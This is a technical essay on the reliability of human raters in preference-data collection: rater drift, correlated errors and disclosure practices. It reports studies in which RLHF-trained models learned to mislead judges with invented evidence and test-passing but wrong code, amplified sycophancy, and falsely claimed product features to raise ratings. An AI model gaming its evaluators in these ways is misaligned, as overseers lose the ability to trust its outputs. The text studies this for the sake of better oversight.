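A change in workers' tastes can reverse the result of an evaluation. Suppose some workers like detailed answers and prefer the model's answers 80% of the time, while the rest like brief ones and prefer the model's 40% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the model wins 60% of comparisons. If only a fifth of the next group of workers like detail, it wins 48%. Every worker may have judged carefully and honestly, so removing unreliable workers wouldn't restore the earlier result. The developer could instead calculate a win rate for each taste and average the two with fixed weights. Equal weights would give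 60% both times. Someone has to choose the weights, for example by matching the proportions among the product's users.

The standard error depends on the number of workers as well as the number of comparisons. When the two tastes are equally common, 1,000 comparisons give a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points if they come from 20 randomly recruited workers, and 2.0 if they come from 200. The usual formula gives 1.5 in both cases because it treats all the comparisons as independent. A developer comparing two versions of a model can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the same workers judge both versions over the same period.

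Public comparison sites can have the same problem, since their visitors may differ from month to month. Without persistent identifiers, nobody can tell whether a model's score moved because new voters arrived or because earlier voters changed their minds.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about how the leading developers monitor workers. In *Preference Data*, Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is also unknown.

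Coyne finds that technical reports often explain their choices about workers only partly or not at all. OpenAI's agreement cut-off for InstructGPT and Anthropic's decision not to filter by agreement, both from 2022, are still among the more specific disclosures. They cover who was allowed to work but not how each worker's accuracy changed afterwards.

Lambert describes a typical order of preference data from a vendor, which arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems while both sides refine the instructions. A worker's errors in those early weeks may reflect the instructions more than the worker, so a record that starts then could make a good worker look poor.

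Small academic studies sometimes disclose more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, reports removing 151 of 972 judgments because they were incomplete, came with a failed attention check or showed other abnormal behaviour. Ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where a worker had rated one response "much better". This makes the test labels more dependable, but the results don't show how well the models do on close pairs.

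For anyone outside a laboratory, the more basic question is whether a dataset records who made each judgment.

| Dataset | Stable worker identifiers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | Scores for AI responses |
| PluriHarms | Yes | Ratings of how harmful prompts are |
| MultiPref | Yes | Four judgments on each pair of AI responses |
| HelpSteer2 | No | Several ratings of each AI response |

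Of these, only MultiPref combines worker identities with several people's choices on the same pair of responses. A developer can publish a random code for each worker instead of a name. The codes, with the time of each judgment, would be enough to fit the models above and to test next-judgment forecasts. They carry some privacy risk when workers also write their own prompts, because readers can then link everything one person wrote.

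## Errors that many workers share

How often a group of workers will be wrong depends both on each worker's error rate and on whether their errors fall on the same items. If five workers each answer two-way questions correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on 5.8% of items.

Now suppose that 10% of the items are misleading, and each worker gets only 20% of those right. To keep the average at 80%, each worker must get 86.7% of the other items right. The majority is then wrong on 94% of the misleading items and 1.9% of the rest, which comes to 11.2% of all items.

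| | Independent errors | Misleading items |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Two workers agree | 68% | 76% |
| Majority wrong | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Unanimous vote wrong | 0.1% | 6.9% |

If misleading items arrive at random, each worker's correctness record looks the same whether errors are independent or shared, so no model fitted to one worker's record can distinguish the two cases. Hiring more workers doesn't correct shared errors either. With 25 workers, the majority's error rate falls below 0.1% if errors are independent, but stays at 10% if a tenth of the items are misleading.

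The Dawid and Skene model fails when workers share errors because it assumes that their errors are independent. As *Snorkel* (2017) explains, the model also assumes that a worker's chance of being right is the same for every item with the same true answer. Under those assumptions, the error of the combined answer shrinks exponentially with the number of workers.

Shared errors are almost impossible to detect from the votes alone. With misleading items, the five workers split 5–0 on 47.3% of items, 4–1 on 38.1% and 3–2 on 14.6%. Five independent workers who were each right 86% of the time would split the same ways on 47.2%, 38.4% and 14.4% of items. A developer without gold labels would therefore overestimate the workers' accuracy and expect the majority to be wrong on about 2% of items, when it is actually wrong on 11%.

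*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) describes a check for correlated errors that needs no gold labels. The check estimates accuracy separately from different groups of three judges and tests whether the estimates contradict each other. This could catch two workers who copy from each other. But in our example every group of three gives the same wrong estimate of 86%, so the check would not detect the correlated errors.

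### Why workers make the same mistake

The simplest cause is a common misconception. If most people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, most workers will approve an answer that repeats it. Workers can also rely on the same superficial signs of quality. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language-model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a false answer can have. Workers are more likely to rely on such signs when a task is beyond all of them, for example when they can't follow a long proof but can see that it is neatly laid out.

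Instructions also cause shared errors. If the guidelines ask for "thorough" answers without warning against padding, careful workers may all reward padding, and those who follow the guidelines most closely may do so most consistently.

Workers share a weakness for flattery, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that training can magnify it. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and workers choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The reward model then scores agreement ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher than correction. In the idealized version of reinforcement learning that the paper analyses, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales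 the results to add up to 1.

If the answers differ only in whether they agree with the false belief, the odds of agreement are multiplied by 1.5^β. The model then agrees 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 5, where a modest leaning among the workers has become the model's usual behaviour. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards favoured agreement on a nontrivial share of prompts, and that the size and sign of the reward gap predicted which way the model's behaviour moved.

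Workers who use the same AI assistant can inherit its mistakes, whether the developer supplies it or the workers use it without saying so. This may not show up in average accuracy. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, seeing candidate answers from Sonnet barely changed people's overall accuracy (62.5% to 61.7%), but the share of items that both the people and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%.

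Gemini, which split each task into subtasks and filled in many of the answers, produced a similar pattern. People's accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong was 36.2% without its help and 21.8% with it, while their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. Choosing from several candidates didn't protect people much from a model's errors. On a lie-detection task, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. The wrong answer may have been more convincing. People couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to its first choice.

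Replacing people with a second AI rater may make errors more correlated. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the human groups and a model, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two sources always fail together. In the five-worker example, a correlation of only 0.25 between any two workers nearly doubled the majority's error rate.

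### Training that makes errors harder to see

Common misconceptions stay fairly stable, but training on human approval can create new shared errors. If workers overlook a certain kind of mistake, answers containing it get higher scores, and the model learns to produce more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained for the task and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write a few simple tests.

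They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They were paid more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
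|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. After training, the models' wrong answers were more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence. One wrong program from a trained model passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model had written a wrong program for the same problem that passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

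The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier. The result also wasn't due to a few gullible people, because error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of judges in the three experiments.

However, the models' training had serious problems. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts 2026) examined the code and found that the question-answering model was given only the opening of each passage. In 86–88% of cases, this opening didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it couldn't reliably reward correct answers, and training could teach the question-answering model little except how to sound right.

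Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. The original researchers replied that limited information is realistic, because people with little time can't check everything either.

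That reply has some merit, but a person who has no time to finish a passage can still look up a quotation, and this reward model couldn't. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. It is better evidence that the same people, working just as hard, can become much worse judges when the outputs change. This narrower claim doesn't depend on whether the training was realistic.

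*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a different kind of experiment, in which a chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see the full product details. A purchase scored −1 if it didn't meet the shopper's requirement. If it did, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

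A language model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings used in training, so this isn't direct evidence about human raters. But the error arose because raters couldn't see the product's specifications, and that cause would apply to people too, however careful they were.

### When the model changes and the worker doesn't

A worker's correctness record depends on both the worker and the outputs they judged. Suppose a worker approves 90% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The developer then trains a model that makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to spot.

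| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong answers the worker approves | 40% | 70% |
| Worker's accuracy | 78% | 84% |
| Wrong answers the worker catches | 60% | 30% |

The worker's running accuracy goes up even though the share of errors they catch has halved. A confusion matrix would separate their accuracy on correct answers from their accuracy on incorrect ones, but one estimated from the old model's answers would still predict that the worker catches 60% of errors.

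Running accuracy adjusts as slowly when the model changes as when a worker does. Suppose a programming judge has the average error rates that Wen and colleagues measured, and the developer has 200 checks from before the training and 20 from after it. The judge's running accuracy is 67%, though they are now right only 54% of the time. The developer should give recent checks more weight and start a new record for each model version, using the old record only as a starting point.

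To find out whether the worker or the model has changed, a developer can mix some of the old model's outputs that workers haven't seen into the new work. If workers judge the old outputs as well as before, their skill hasn't declined. If they do worse on both old and new outputs, fatigue or new instructions are more likely causes.

### How well people judge strong models

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked more than 420 people without specialist training to answer questions that GPT-5-mini had also answered. The results show whether people could work out the right answer themselves, because they weren't marking the model's answers.

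| Task | One person | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a web search | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Deception (Hidden Agenda) | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
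| All eight tasks | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

If three people were each right 73.3% of the time on Web of Lies and erred independently, their majority vote would have been right at least 82% of the time. Voting did not improve accuracy, which suggests that people failed on the same items, though with 60 items some of the gap may be luck. Across all the tasks, people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of items, which is less than a third of the model's errors.

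Xu and colleagues also collected answers with AI help on the items where the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model got right. On items it got wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. This is less worrying than the fall that Shi and colleagues found, but in both studies the help was least useful when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs it.

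*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. People checked cases against the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who hasn't responded. Unaided, they did worse than the AI on every requirement. With its recommendations, they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more by accepting good advice than they lost by accepting bad advice. Some still accepted wrong recommendations on items that unaided people got right, so overall accuracy can improve even as people begin to share some errors.

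The form of help also matters. The over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found seemed to weaken when people saw two contrasting outputs in a debate. But the debate also didn't help them on items the AI had got right, so they may have ignored it.

None of these studies measures expert workers judging the strongest current models. Experts would probably do much better than the general public on the science questions, but a stronger model's remaining mistakes would probably be harder to find than GPT-5-mini's.

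### Finding errors that everyone makes

Jung and Lease warned in 2015 that comparing workers with one another, unlike checking them against expert gold labels, "cannot safeguard against systematic crowd bias or crowd collusion". Detecting an error that workers share requires information from a source that doesn't share it.

Some tasks come with that information. In the pilot study by Wen and colleagues, judges wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, while the full set contained about 34. Running the full set exposes many errors that the judges' own tests miss, as long as the model wasn't trained to pass the same tests.

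Where no such test exists, experts can label a random sample of fresh outputs. In the five-worker example, 100 expert labels would be enough to tell an expected majority error rate of 2% from the true rate of 11%, with no more than about a 3% chance of a mistake either way. This is manageable because one sample covers the whole workforce. The sample needs to include items on which all five workers agreed, because these account for 29% of the majority's errors, and a project that sends only disagreements to its experts will never find them.

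Planted flaws, like those suggested earlier for hard gold checks, are cheaper, but they measure how well workers catch one kind of error, and the mistakes that survive training may be of another kind. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, this method had identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the model trained to win approval.

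Another option is to judge the same output by a different method. Liang and colleagues showed raters a simulated outcome, such as whether a recommended television met the shopper's needs, before they rated the output. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and the actual value of purchases, and the new chatbot also did better in a study with human users. This works best when outcomes arrive quickly and someone can simulate them reasonably well. The second method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the workers, provided it fails on different items.

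### When no expert can settle the answer

All these methods become weaker when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the experts in our example share the workers' misconception, so that every gold label on the misleading items is wrong. Each worker will then appear to be right on 80% of those items instead of 20%, and on 86% of all items. Agreement between workers gave the same estimate, so the developer may take the match as confirmation. The rare worker who gets the misleading items right will look worse than the others.

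Reliable gold labels are already hard to find for difficult oversight tasks. Shi and colleagues wanted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or a carefully prepared answer key. They reviewed more than 40 candidates and used eight, though they rejected some of the others for reasons unrelated to label quality, such as being too easy for the models. Even Humanity's Last Exam has an answer key, because specialists wrote its questions. An AI-written research plan has no answer key until someone carries it out, and a policy that should reduce harm over 20 years may never have a clear one.

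Splitting a hard question into parts that people can check may help, but only if the parts together answer the original question. Xu and colleagues had a model divide conversations into subtasks to help people judge whether an AI was being deceptive. The subtasks covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI was acting suspiciously. On all three deception datasets, people did no better with this help than without it.

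When no expert can settle the answer, a developer can still test workers on similar questions with known answers. But the forecast then depends on the assumption that people make the same kinds of errors on both sets of questions, which the developer cannot test directly.

### Adding the item and the model to the forecast

A defender of per-worker models can reply that these problems come from leaving out information. The forecast can include the kind of item, the model version that produced it, and features such as length, number of citations and whether the answer agrees with the user. The effects of these inputs can also vary by worker, since one worker may be fooled by citations that another would check.

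In the five-worker example, suppose the developer can identify the misleading items and has enough gold labels to learn that workers usually get them wrong. The predicted chance that a worker is right on those items falls from 80% to 20%, so the developer knows to have them reviewed. Reversing the majority's answer on them would cut the majority's overall error rate from 11.2% to 2.3%.

This reply has theoretical support. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) considers two groups of workers, each expert on one type of item and ignorant of the other. The ordinary Dawid and Skene model's errors fall exponentially when its assumptions hold, but can't do so with these workers. The paper suggests estimating the types of both items and workers, which is harder because neither is known in advance.

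A new model version can be easier to handle, since its effect may be similar for most workers. Detecting a rise in errors like the one on programs, from 31% to 46%, takes about 120 checks of the new outputs. These can be spread over the whole workforce, so 60 workers would need two each. The developer could then lower its prediction of every worker's accuracy at once, and use later checks to find the workers who make fewer of the new errors than their colleagues.

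The reply works only for errors that someone has already recognized. If the developer doesn't know that a group of items misleads workers, they can't add a feature to identify those items. If no gold label exposes the error either, the model will learn to predict that workers are right whenever they make it.
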